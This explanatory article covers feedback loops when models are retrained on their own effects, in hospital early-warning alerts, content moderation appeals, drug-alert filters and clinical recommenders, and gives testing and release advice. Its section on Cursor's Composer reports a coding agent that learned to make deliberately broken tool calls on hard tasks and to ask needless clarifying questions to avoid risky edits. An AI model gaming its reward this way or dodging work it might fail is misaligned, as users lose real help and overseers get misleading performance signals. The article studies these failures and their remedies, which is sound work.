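Keeping older data slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the hospital keeps 1,000 records from before the launch and adds 1,000 alerted patients at each update, the learned risk falls from 30% to 22.5%, then 20%, then 18.75%. The alert stops after the third update instead of the first. One period without alerts raises the learned risk to 21%, and the alert returns. After that, the estimate stays near the threshold.

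The 15% is accurate for patients who received the alert and the treatment that followed. But a doctor deciding whether to act needs to know the risk without the alert and treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in causal terms. Once a score prompts interventions, it affects the outcome it predicts, and a replacement model that ignores this effect is miscalibrated.

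The effect can also mislead teams building a model from scratch, because hospitals had warning systems and effective treatments long before machine learning. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (*The early warning paradox*, 2025) tested two measurements on data from King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin can mean that a patient is bleeding, which doctors can treat, yet it predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance. Age, which nobody can treat, predicted it far better. The researchers kept the comparison deliberately crude, and other factors may have contributed, but the result suggests that a model trained on such records may learn to identify patients who will die whatever doctors do.

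A hospital can't assume that its alerts prevent harm, either. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials in which alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did but left patients no better off. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the control group. If an alert leads to harmful treatment, the labels are biased in the opposite direction, because the extra deaths make the warnings look correct.

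One model can also contaminate the data used to train another. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises a simulation study from Mount Sinai in which retraining helped at first and could then make a model worse. It adds that a model that prevents sepsis also prevents some of the resulting deaths, which changes the data for any later model that predicts death. A team therefore needs to log the alerts of every model its patients were exposed to, including those it didn't build.

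### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch is a warning system for the general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour, it estimates which patients are likely to die or need intensive care, and sends an alert to the doctors' phones when the risk is high. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 2.6 alerts a day.

There is some evidence that the alerts save lives. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *CHARTwatch reduces risk of unanticipated death by 26%* (2024) reports on a study of the ward before and after the launch. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, the study compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine with 8,470 to units that had no alerts. The comparison units help to rule out changes that affected the whole hospital. But the study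 did not assign patients at random, so other changes on the ward may explain part of the fall in unanticipated deaths.

Whether the hospital could safely retrain CHARTwatch depends on how many outcomes its alerts change. In a 2025 research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues examined 100 consecutive alerts using clinician surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians classed 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They took more action after alerts they agreed with. If they would have acted anyway on the alerts they expected, and did little about those they disputed, only about 30 of the 100 alerts could have changed a patient's care.

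The team then simulated retraining, assuming that alerts save 10%, 30% or 50% of the patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. The 10% assumption came closest to what they observed. They conclude that contamination lowers CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses add up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by one percentage point, for example, five would reduce it from 76% to 71%. They do not appear to have published a full paper since, so the poster, which covers one hospital and 100 alerts, remains the main evidence.

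CHARTwatch could also suffer from self-confirming errors. Its developers trained it to predict four outcomes, including transfer to intensive care and transfer to palliative care. The hospital emails its palliative care team a daily list of patients newly rated as high risk, so an alert may lead to a transfer that then counts as a correct prediction. If alerts saved 150 of 300 patients at risk and caused 150 unnecessary transfers among patients not at risk, the log would show 300 bad outcomes, the same number as without alerts, but 300 of the labels would be wrong.

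The published figures for CHARTwatch don't show which effect is larger. Among alerted patients, the share who died or went to intensive care was 17% in the silent test and 26% after the launch. The share who had any of a broader set of four outcomes fell from 31% to 27%. Alerts may have both raised and lowered these figures, but the pandemic also disrupted the ward during the silent test.

Alerts can alter a model's inputs as well as its labels. The hospital's protocol calls for nurses to check vital signs every four hours after an alert. The model's inputs include whether nurses took each measurement in the last six hours and how long ago they last took it. A retrained model could therefore treat frequent checks as a sign of danger when they result only from an earlier alert. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, warns of this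 kind of feedback loop.

### Does dropping the apparent false alarms work?

Colacci and colleagues also tested retraining without the alerted patients who had no bad outcome. The reasoning is that some of those patients stayed well only because of the alert, so their labels are suspect. This seemed to help in the simulation, and they write in the poster that it "may help mitigate contamination bias".

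The remedy has a serious side effect, because it keeps only the alerted patients who deteriorated. In the example where action saves half of those at risk, the remedy removes 850 of the 1,000 alerted patients: 150 with misleading labels and 700 who would have stayed well anyway. The 150 who remain are all labeled "deteriorated", and training on them alone would lead the model to predict a 100% risk for such patients.

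Older records reduce this effect. The table shows a hypothetical hospital that starts with records of 1,000 similar patients from before the launch, 300 of whom deteriorated, and adds records of 1,000 alerted patients at each update. The true risk without the alert stays at 30%.

| What the team does with alerted patients | Learned risk if action saves 10%, after 1 update | After 3 updates | Learned risk if action saves 50%, after 1 update | After 3 updates |
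|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 28.5% | 27.8% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| Drops those without a bad outcome | 44.9% | 61.3% | 39.1% | 51.7% |
| Drops them all | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If an alert saves only 10% of the patients at risk, as the poster suggests for CHARTwatch, the remedy distorts the risk estimates far more than the contamination does. It does keep the alert firing, but the model would also overestimate risk for similar patients who are less ill, and the hospital would get more false alarms. The AUC may not reveal the problem, because the alerted patients still rank above the others even when their predicted risks are twice as high as they should be.

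Removing flagged patients who had no bad outcome from the training data would make self-confirming errors worse. When a wrong prediction leads to a death or a needless transfer, that counts as a bad outcome and the patient stays in the data, while patients whom the model wrongly flagged without consequence are removed.

Dropping every alerted patient avoids both problems. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulations, it came closest to an ideal method with perfect information about which labels were wrong, and it was again the best remedy in 2022. But the model learns nothing new about the patients it flags. If a better drug halves their true risk to 15%, the model will keep predicting 30%. The method also needs clean records from before the launch, which become less relevant every year.

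### Correcting performance figures for the harm that people prevented

Prevented harm also distorts the figures that tell a hospital whether its model still works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, propose a correction that estimates how often patients would have deteriorated without the model. For precision, it amounts to

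true precision = observed precision + (harm prevented ÷ share of patients alerted)

where "harm prevented" is the fall in the rate of bad outcomes, across all patients, that the model caused.

Suppose the ward has 10,000 patients and the model alerts doctors to 1,000 of them. Of those 1,000, 150 deteriorate, so the observed precision is 15%. Another 150 would have deteriorated without the alert, so the alerts prevented harm to 1.5% of all patients. Dividing that 1.5% by the 10% of patients alerted gives 15%, and adding this to the observed precision gives a true precision of 30%.

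| Measure | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: alerted patients who would deteriorate | 15% | 30% |
| Recall: deteriorating patients whom the model flags | 25% | 40% |
| Patients who would stay well whom the model clears | 91% | 92% |
| Patients without an alert who stay well | 95% | 95% |

The last row needs no correction, because the method assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

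Nobody can count the 150 prevented cases directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from the treatment's effect and the increase in its use. For example, if doctors treated 4% of patients before the launch and 14% afterwards, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 15 percentage points, the extra treatment prevented harm in 10% × 15% = 1.5% of patients. If the team wrongly assumes a reduction of 20 points, the corrected precision becomes 35%. It would be 25% with an assumed reduction of 10 points.

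In one set of simulations where alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, uncorrected recall was off by about 40% of its true value and uncorrected precision by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. But the simulations used correct assumptions about the treatment's effect, whereas in practice a hospital has to estimate that effect from records in which doctors treat the sickest patients most often. An unrecorded reason for treating someone can bias the estimate, and no test on the same records can rule this out.

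The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient. CHARTwatch violates two of the method's assumptions because it makes a new prediction every hour and shows nurses the risk group of every patient on the ward, even those without an alert.

Ansari and colleagues caution against the seemingly simpler solution of adding the treatment to the model as an input. Because doctors treat patients who are already in danger, the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

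Correcting the performance figures doesn't repair the labels, because it doesn't identify which 150 of the 850 alerted patients who stayed well would have deteriorated without treatment. A team could count each of the 850 as 0.18 of a deterioration, which would bring the total back to about 300. Ansari and colleagues don't propose this, and any error in the estimated treatment effect would carry over into the labels.

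The most direct way to measure the risk without the alert is to withhold the alert from a small random share of patients. If the hospital withheld it from 50 of the 1,000, about 15 would deteriorate, giving an estimated risk of 30%, with a 95% interval of about 13 points either way. The alert would have prevented seven or eight of those deteriorations. Such a trial is easier to justify before a hospital knows that its alerts work.

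Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, recommend trial designs whose data can help assess later versions of a model. Their approach accounts for how a model's effect depends on its users' trust, so outcomes from a version that doctors distrusted may not apply to one that they follow.

Between trials, a hospital can watch for warning signs that don't depend on outcomes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four deployed clinical systems at one healthcare organisation and found that missing inputs and data delays gave early signs of trouble, while outcome labels arrived late. He excluded systems that were retrained during the study, so the results don't show how well these signals work across updates. The signals also can't show whether a predicted risk of 15% reflects a real improvement in patients' health or doctors' responses to the alert.

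## Models that learn to avoid challenges instead of errors

An operator can skip the labels and train a model directly to produce fewer challenges. Although most overturned removals are mistakes, a model can reduce their number either by making fewer mistakes or by taking fewer of the actions that people challenge, right or wrong. Training rewards both, so the result may be challenge avoidance, in which the model drops actions because people object to them and keeps making mistakes where nobody does.

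Suppose the example platform's model stops removing 20,000 of group A's posts, a typical cross-section of those it removes now. That ends 2,000 wrong removals and leaves up 18,000 posts that break the rules. Overturned removals fall by 42%, from 2,308 to 1,328. Doing the same for 20,000 of group B's posts ends just as many wrong removals and leaves up just as many violating posts, but overturned removals fall by only 116, or 5%. Training on overturned removals would therefore favour leniency towards group A more than eight times as strongly as the same leniency towards group B.

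Using the overturn rate as the target doesn't help. With 80,000 removals remaining, the cut in group A would lower the rate from 2.3% to 1.7%, but the same cut in group B would raise it to 2.7% and look like a deterioration.

A model can get very little reward for correcting real mistakes. If it stopped 2,000 wrong removals in group B and changed nothing else, overturned removals would fall by 80. The 18,000 violating posts that stay up in group A account for 180 of the drop of 980, because reviewers there mistakenly restore 1% of rightly removed posts. Leaving those posts up would therefore earn more than twice as much reward as fixing the 2,000 errors in group B.

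### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

The clearest public accounts of training on users' reactions come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Tab, guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely and outputs that earn a low one less likely. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

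0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by showing a suggestion when p is above 25% and by showing nothing when p is below it.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, 1,000 suggestions with 300 accepted would become 790 with about 303 accepted, so programmers would accept about as many as before and ignore about 210 fewer. These are the company's own figures and don't measure the quality of the accepted code, but this reduction looks like a real gain.

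It worked because a programmer sees every suggestion and can accept or ignore it with almost no effort, whereas many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. If the example platform copied the scheme and gave the model 0.05 for a removal that stands, −0.95 for one that reviewers overturn, and 0 for leaving a post up, the model would remove any post with less than a 5% chance of being overturned. A harmless post from group B has a 4% chance (5% of authors appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed), so the model would remove it even if it predicted with certainty that the post was harmless. In group A, it would leave up any post with more than about a 10% chance of being harmless.

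### A coding agent that avoided likely failures

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, on its users' reactions. In a March 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it. They report two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

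Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour without the model planning it. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail and earn a negative reward, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, so other responses become more likely. These include broken calls, which earn no negative reward because they are discarded from the training data. On an easy task, most attempts succeed, and training reinforces them. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

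The other behaviour was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had a quirk and never discouraged unnecessary ones. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise that share.

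Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating in live use than in a simulation, because real users are less forgiving and each attempt becomes a bug report. That is true only if users' annoyance affects the reward. In the case of the broken calls, the pipeline discarded the examples that would have shown that annoyance.

They also report an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, of training Composer 1.5 on users' reactions:

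| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The test covers the training method as a whole, so it doesn't measure the effect of the two fixes. The agent could also improve on the first measure by avoiding risky edits. If Cursor measures the share of the agent's edits that stay in the code, an agent that attempts only safe edits will score well.

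### How a correct recommendation disappears

In a recommender, challenge avoidance can take the form of suppression bias, introduced earlier through 35 of 50 clinicians overriding a heart-failure drug that they lacked the skill to start. Singh and colleagues illustrate it further with override rates by experience. Experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%, and the rate for all of them together is 55%. A model that sees only the 55% would conclude that the drug is a doubtful choice. Singh and colleagues read the 15% as the evidence about the drug and the rise from 15% to 80% as evidence about skill. (The figures are illustrative, and their reading assumes that the experienced internists are usually right.)

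The table applies these rates to 2,000 patients. It assumes that clinicians who override a drug recommendation refer the patient to a cardiologist, and that those who override a referral start the drug. The last column uses invented numbers to show what might happen after the retrained system recommends referral to everyone.

| Clinicians | Patients | Overrides when the system recommends the drug | Overrides when it recommends referral |
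|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced internists | 500 | 75 (15%) | 200 (40%) |
| Mid-career nurse practitioners | 700 | 385 (55%) | 35 (5%) |
| Early-career nurse practitioners | 800 | 640 (80%) | 8 (1%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,100 (55%) | 243 (12%) |

A manager would see the override rate fall from 55% to 12%, but the number of patients who start the drug straight away also falls, from 900 to 243. The other 657 wait for a cardiologist, although the drug lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%, according to research that Singh and colleagues cite.

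Giving skilled clinicians more weight would help in this example, but not if they have other reasons to refer. Under fee-for-service, where a clinic is paid for each visit, a referral brings in more billing and spares the doctor some liability. A doctor may refer by habit after years in such a clinic. Singh and colleagues therefore distinguish skill in carrying out a treatment from "alignment capability", the tendency to choose what is best for the patient. Their formulas still use a single capability score, so a recommender trained in such a clinic could give these referrals the most weight.

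### Why the loop doesn't correct itself

A recommender stops showing actions that it ranks low. Clinicians can't accept or override a recommendation they never see, so the log gains no new evidence about it. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. Their example is an organisation that has trained its clinicians to send few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's referrals, so the system suggests fewer, and the small group of patients who need a cardiologist go unnoticed. When those patients get worse, their decline looks ordinary in the records, and nothing connects it to the missing referral.

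The usual measures all look good while this happens. Override rates are low, the recommender's scores agree with what clinicians do, and the estimates of clinicians' skill have stabilized.

In the previous section, a hospital's alert kept switching off and on. It came back because the model was trained on whether patients deteriorated, which the hospital recorded with or without an alert. A model trained on overrides lacks that protection, because people can override a model only after it has acted.

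When a system replaces one recommendation with another, clinicians' overrides still provide some evidence of the model's mistake. Singh and colleagues' claim that the model has no path to discovering its mistake is strictly true only when the system makes no recommendation. In the table, clinicians overrode 243 referrals in order to start the drug, and each override labels the drug as the better choice. Whether these labels are enough to correct the model depends on how the team counts the 1,757 referrals that clinicians accepted. If each acceptance counts as 0.3 of a vote for referral over the drug, they add up to 527 votes against the drug's 243, and the drug stays suppressed.

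When a moderation model leaves a post up, the author has nothing to appeal. Users who reported the post can sometimes appeal, but Automattic's figures suggest that these appeals correct almost no mistakes. Removing harmless posts whose authors don't appeal is an equally persistent mistake, because each removal looks like a success.

### Filters that hide the alerts doctors dismiss

Hospitals have a strong reason to suppress drug alerts, because doctors who see too many begin to ignore the important ones. Several research teams have trained filters to predict which alerts a doctor will dismiss. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, developed one using 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a university hospital in Taiwan. When the model predicts that a doctor will reject an alert, they propose hiding it or showing it without interrupting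 her.

The best model, a neural network, recognised 87% of the alerts that doctors accepted and 83% of those they rejected. A hospital that used it to hide the alerts it classed as rejected would also hide about 13% of the accepted ones, which would make up about 18% of all hidden alerts.

Those figures count only accepted alerts as useful, so they leave out good warnings that doctors wrongly dismissed. There could be many of these. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors accepted 40% of all interaction alerts, and about 32% of the overrides that reviewers checked were inappropriate. The risks from these inappropriate overrides included sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin.

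Suppose a filter with the Taiwanese model's error rates handled 1,000 such alerts, of which doctors accepted 400 and overrode 600. It would hide 52 of the accepted alerts and 498 of the overridden ones. If doctors should have heeded 32% of those 498, the filter would be hiding about 159 more valid alerts. In total, about 210 of the 550 hidden alerts (38%) would be valid, four times the 52 that count as errors in the model's published accuracy. This is a rough calculation that combines data from two countries and two types of alert, and the 32% comes from the doctors who overrode most often.

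The Taiwanese model also takes the doctor's identity as an input, along with the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the drug and the department. It can therefore learn that a particular doctor dismisses almost every alert and hide most of them from her. If she is careless, she may need them most. Poly and colleagues propose recording every hidden alert and emailing each doctor a weekly report. This offers some protection, but a patient could take the wrong drug for days before the report arrives.

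A filter can be more cautious. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts generated by clinical decision support systems* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, including one by Liu and colleagues (2022) of nearly 3.5 million alerts at an American university hospital. Liu and colleagues set their models to keep at least 99% of the alerts that succeeded in changing what the user did. The models still filtered out between 14% and 54% of all alerts, depending on the method. However, at most 19% of the remaining alerts succeeded, so users would still ignore most of the alerts they see. This setting also protects only the alerts that users heeded.

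Only two of the ten studies put their system into practice, and none tested it at another hospital. It is therefore unclear how often filters trained on overrides have harmed patients, but the risk is well recognised. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that filters relying on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. Its method instead looks for evidence that a patient has already taken the drug safely, which would make an allergy alert unnecessary regardless of how her doctor usually responds.

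### Robots that train on human takeovers

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem in a simpler form. A person watches a robot and takes control when it does something wrong, and the team trains the robot on these takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarizes earlier methods, some of which store the person's corrective actions as examples to copy. A method called RLIF instead gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins, and *MILE* (2025) notes that approaches of this kind give zero reward at all other times.

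Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this on a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The version trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, where it could be stopped, and so never landed.

They explain the result by the number of behaviours that would avoid every intervention. If the supervisor steps in at any departure from the best action, only the best behaviour avoids interventions, and training on the interventions works. If she steps in only for one dangerous action, many behaviours avoid interventions, including useless ones. Appeals give much weaker guidance than a supervisor who corrects every mistake, because the platform hears only about removals, and only from some authors. Removing nothing would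 therefore end all appeals.

Their remedy adds a penalty for departing from the behaviour that the robot had before:

reward = −(1 if the supervisor intervenes, otherwise 0) − ω × (distance from the earlier behaviour)

ω sets the strength of the penalty. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best behaviour under this rule needs no more interventions than the earlier one did. In their simulations, the craft then landed, and the method also beat RLIF on other tasks, especially when interventions were rare or uninformative. Changing ω within a factor of about ten made little difference.

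The earlier behaviour must contain some knowledge of the task. When the researchers started from a robot that had itself trained only on interventions, the penalty hardly changed its success rate of about 50%. All the supervisors were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method copes with people, who tire or lose interest. (It did tolerate delayed and randomly mistaken interventions.)

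On the example platform, a penalty for departing from the old model would make the retrained model less likely to suddenly stop 20,000 removals in group A. It would also preserve most of the 6,000 wrong removals in group B, because the old model made them and few people objected. The penalty would therefore limit new avoidance of challenges, but the platform would still need another way to find old mistakes.

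### Scoring correct decisions and silence

The most direct defence is to reward the model for being right on cases that experts judged in a random audit, and to use challenges only as extra examples with corrected weights. The audit has to include posts that the model left up. If the model then stops removing 20,000 typical posts from either group, it makes 2,000 fewer wrong removals but misses 18,000 more violations. That change raises the reward only if the platform considers a wrong removal more than nine times as bad as a missed violation. The platform can debate and choose that ratio, whereas training on overturned removals sets the penalty for a missed violation to zero without anyone deciding that it should.

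The audited share can't be too small. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) analyses a college that retrains its admissions model mostly on the model's own decisions, while applicants adapt to what the model accepts. Xie and Zhang prove that the model accepts a larger share of applicants each round. With too few human labels per machine label, it eventually accepts nearly everyone, and under some conditions the share of applicants who are qualified falls. In their experiments, five human labels per 100 machine labels were too few on many datasets. Applicants' adaptation causes this drift, so the 5% figure doesn't carry over to appeals. But the example platform has only about two audits per 100 uncontested removals (2,000 for 93,020), and the people affected by a drift like this would also welcome it.

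The reward also has to cover cases where the model does nothing, asks a question or fails to produce a valid output. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%. A penalty of 0.2 per question lowers that threshold to 40%. The penalty shouldn't be so high that the agent guesses when a request is ambiguous, so a team could waive it where reviewers agree that the question was necessary. Discarding a case is also a choice about its reward, as with Composer's broken calls, so a team should check whether some kinds of output are discarded more often after each update.

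Another defence is to keep showing a random share of the recommendations that the model now suppresses. Singh and colleagues recommend periodically bringing back low-scoring recommendations and checking them against cases set aside for validation. If the system went on recommending the heart drug to a random 5% of the 2,000 patients, experienced internists would see about 25 of those 100 patients. At the earlier rates, they would accept the recommendation for about 21, while early-career nurse practitioners would override it for 32 of their 40. That pattern would show the team that clinicians' rejections depend heavily on experience, though it wouldn't prove that the drug is right.

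The system can also help clinicians accept a difficult recommendation. In the framework Singh and colleagues propose, a less experienced clinician would see the drug along with the patient's kidney function and potassium, a note that both are within range, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. If overrides fall among clinicians who get this help, the hospital has removed a cause of the overrides and kept the treatment.

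A pharmacist should use each patient's chart to judge a random sample of the drug alerts that the filter hides, because the doctor's reaction would reflect the same habits the filter learned from. A platform shouldn't remove a random share of the posts it now leaves up to see who appeals, since experts can judge those posts while they stay up.

Singh and colleagues advise monitoring the recommendations that a system no longer makes as well as those it does. Without any new labels, a team can run the old and new models on the same stored cases and list the actions that only the old one takes, by type and group. On the example platform, this list would show 20,000 missing removals, all in group A, whereas a chart of overturned removals would show a 42% improvement. Experts then have to review the listed cases and judge whether the model was right to stop acting on them.

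### When fewer challenges are a real improvement

A drop in challenges is often desirable. Singh and colleagues expect overrides to fall as the recommender learns from clinicians' judgement. In the study described earlier, only 7.3% of frequently dismissed alerts were clinically relevant, so hiding most of the others would have spared doctors many pointless clicks. A team therefore can't tell whether a falling count is good or bad until it knows the cause.

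| Change on the example platform | Overturned removals (2,308 before) | Wrong removals (10,000 before) | Extra violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops 2,000 wrong removals in group A | 1,508 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Model stops 2,000 wrong removals in group B | 2,228 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Model stops removing 20,000 typical posts in group A | 1,328 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Model stops removing 20,000 typical posts in group B | 2,192 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
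| A longer form puts off half of all appeals | 1,154 | 10,000 | 0 |

The form produces the largest fall without correcting any errors. A real improvement means fewer wrong removals with no rise in missed violations, and the platform can estimate both only by auditing removed posts and posts left up.

Counting totals alongside percentages also helps. Graafsma and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Segal and colleagues of MedAware, a machine-learning system that an Israeli hospital ran alongside its old rule-based alerts. The old system raised alerts on 37.1% of prescriptions, and 16% of these alerts were clinically relevant. MedAware raised alerts equal in number to 0.4% of prescriptions, and 85% of them were relevant. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the same comparison as nearly 100 times fewer alerts and over eight times as many prescribing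 changes.

The eightfold figure matches the share of alerts that changed a prescription, 43% for MedAware against 5.3% for the old system. But for every 10,000 prescriptions, the old system raised about 3,710 alerts, of which about 590 were relevant and 200 led to a change. MedAware raised 40, of which 34 were relevant and 17 led to a change. A hospital that replaced the old system with MedAware could have lost hundreds of relevant warnings while its percentages improved. Running both keeps those warnings and adds others, since 60% of MedAware's alerts came from monitoring patients after the prescription, which the old system didn't do. Tab avoided a similar loss, as the total number of accepted suggestions held steady while the number shown fell.

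Override rates can also help if the team separates them by users' skill. In the heart-drug table, the overall rate fell from 55% to 12%, but the experienced internists' rate rose from 15% to 40% because they now had to override referrals. If the recommender had improved, their rate should have fallen too. This check fails if the internists accept every recommendation or if they all habitually refer patients, so the hospital should also compare the recommendations with clinical guidelines and patient outcomes.

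## Testing, releasing and reviewing a retrained model

People already depend on the model being replaced, so the team has to show that the retrained model makes fewer mistakes on the cases both would face. Appeals and overrides are the easiest evidence to get, but they can make a new model look better when it isn't. A careful team chooses its test before training, compares the old and new models on it, runs the new one without acting on its outputs, releases it in stages and keeps the old one ready to restore.

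### A test set that appeals didn't select

The team first builds a test set from a random sample of recent removals and of posts that stayed up, whether or not anyone appealed. Experts judge each post without seeing any model's answer or any appeal decision. The team then freezes the set and doesn't use it to train or to choose a threshold. A removed post keeps its expert label even if its author later appeals. The example platform trained on its 2,000 audited removals, so they can't also serve as its test set, and it needs a second sample.

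Appeals make a bad test set. If the platform tested only on the 2,308 removals that reviewers overturned, the old model would score 0%, because it made all of those removals, and a model that removed nothing would score 100%. Adding the upheld removals helps, but the labels still contain the reviewers' 928 mistakes. On all 6,980 appeals, a model that was always right would therefore score 86.7%, while one that copied the reviewers would score 100%.

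Letting labellers see a model's answers also distorts the test. Suppose an old model and a new one each misjudge 100 of 1,000 test posts, with no mistakes in common. If the labellers see the new model's answers and accept 40 of its mistakes, it appears to make only 60. The old model appears to make 140, because it was right on those 40 posts and the labels are wrong. The new model scores 94% and the old one 86%, though both are 90% accurate. The same thing can happen if a language model closely related to the new model writes the labels.

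Even a good test set becomes less reliable when it is reused to choose between models. If a team tries 20 candidate models on the same 1,000 removals, and all of them are really 90% precise, the highest score will be about 92% by chance (assuming that their errors are unrelated). Agarwal and colleagues warn that tuning a model against a known audit set can make the model look better in the audit than it is. The team should choose among candidates on a separate set, test the winner once, and add freshly sampled cases for the next release. After a policy change, experts have to judge the old test cases again under the new rules, or the test will favor models that follow the old ones.

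For payments, the equivalent test set is a let-through sample with its weights. For hospital alerts, it is a random group of patients whose alerts the hospital withheld, where withholding them is ethical.

### Comparing the old and new models

Suppose the example platform retrains its model on appeals. The new version removes the same 90,000 violating posts. It stops 60% of the wrong removals in group A, which supplied most of the corrections, and 10% of those in group B. But it also removes 3,000 harmless posts that the old model left up, 400 from group A and 2,600 from group B.

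| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals among the 6,980 appeals | 2,300 | 1,070 |
| All wrong removals, group A | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| All wrong removals, group B | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| All wrong removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The new model makes as many mistakes as the old one, but 2,000 of them have shifted from group A to group B. If the appealed mistakes are typical of each group, the new model seems to have more than halved its mistakes when tested on the old appeals. Those appeals can't include its 3,000 new mistakes, because nobody could appeal a removal that hadn't happened yet.

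A random test would also miss the shift if it measured only overall precision, which is 90% for both models. By group, the new model's precision is 94.7% in group A and 87.1% in group B. The test also has to be large enough to detect the drop in group B. If experts judged separate samples of 1,000 group B removals from each model, they would find a difference of about 2.9 points with a margin of error of 2.8. With 250 removals from each model, the margin would be 5.6 points, and the platform could easily conclude that group B was no worse off.

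Comparing the two models takes fewer expert judgments if both run on the same month of stored posts and experts judge only a random sample of the posts on which the models disagree. Posts that both models treat the same way add equally to each model's mistakes, so they don't affect the difference. Here the models disagree on only 6,000 posts. In a sample of 300 posts that only the new model removes, about 260 would come from group B, and all 300 would be harmless. Experts still need the full test set to find out how often both models are wrong on the same post.

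The old model got those 3,000 posts right, so the team should check them separately. Besides the random test, the team can keep a fixed list of cases with settled answers, such as the harmless dialect word and each exemption in the policy. Because someone chose these cases by hand, the team should record each result as a pass or fail and not use the results to estimate an error rate.

The team should write down its release criteria before it sees any results. For example, it might require fewer wrong removals overall, a drop of no more than one point in any group's precision, and no rise in missed violations. The platform's new model would fail the first two conditions. Without criteria set in advance, someone who wanted to release it could point to the improvement in group A.

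### Silent running, staged release and a way back

A silent run is a good time to find engineering faults, though it can't show how people will respond to the new model. The team checks that the model gives a stored post the same score in the live system as it did in testing, that no inputs are missing or late, and that the number of removals the model would make in each group matches the forecast.

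The next step is to give the new model a small random share of the decisions and then increase it, for example from 1% to 10% to half. On a platform, the team should assign each author, rather than each post, to one model, because an author whose posts went through both models would react to a mixture of the two. In a hospital, it may be better to assign whole wards, since a doctor who learns something from one patient's alert will use it with the next patient.

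The old model should keep handling a random share of cases until the rollout ends. Authors in both groups then use the same appeal form and have the same reviewers in the same weeks, so a change in the form affects both groups. Appeals will still miss most mistakes, so experts have to audit both groups. At the 1% stage, the example platform would have about 80 wrong removals in group B under the new model and 60 in an equally large group under the old one, a difference that could be due to chance. The first stage is meant to catch gross failures. Detecting smaller ones takes more cases or more time, and in payments each stage would need about two months for the disputes to arrive.

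To be able to return to the old model, the team needs to store it with its threshold, the code that prepares its inputs and the policy version it enforced, and check from time to time that it still runs. The team also needs to decide in advance which result triggers a return and who can order it. Switching back doesn't undo the new model's decisions, so the team needs a list of the posts that model removed to review. It should also keep the new model's uncontested removals out of the next training set.

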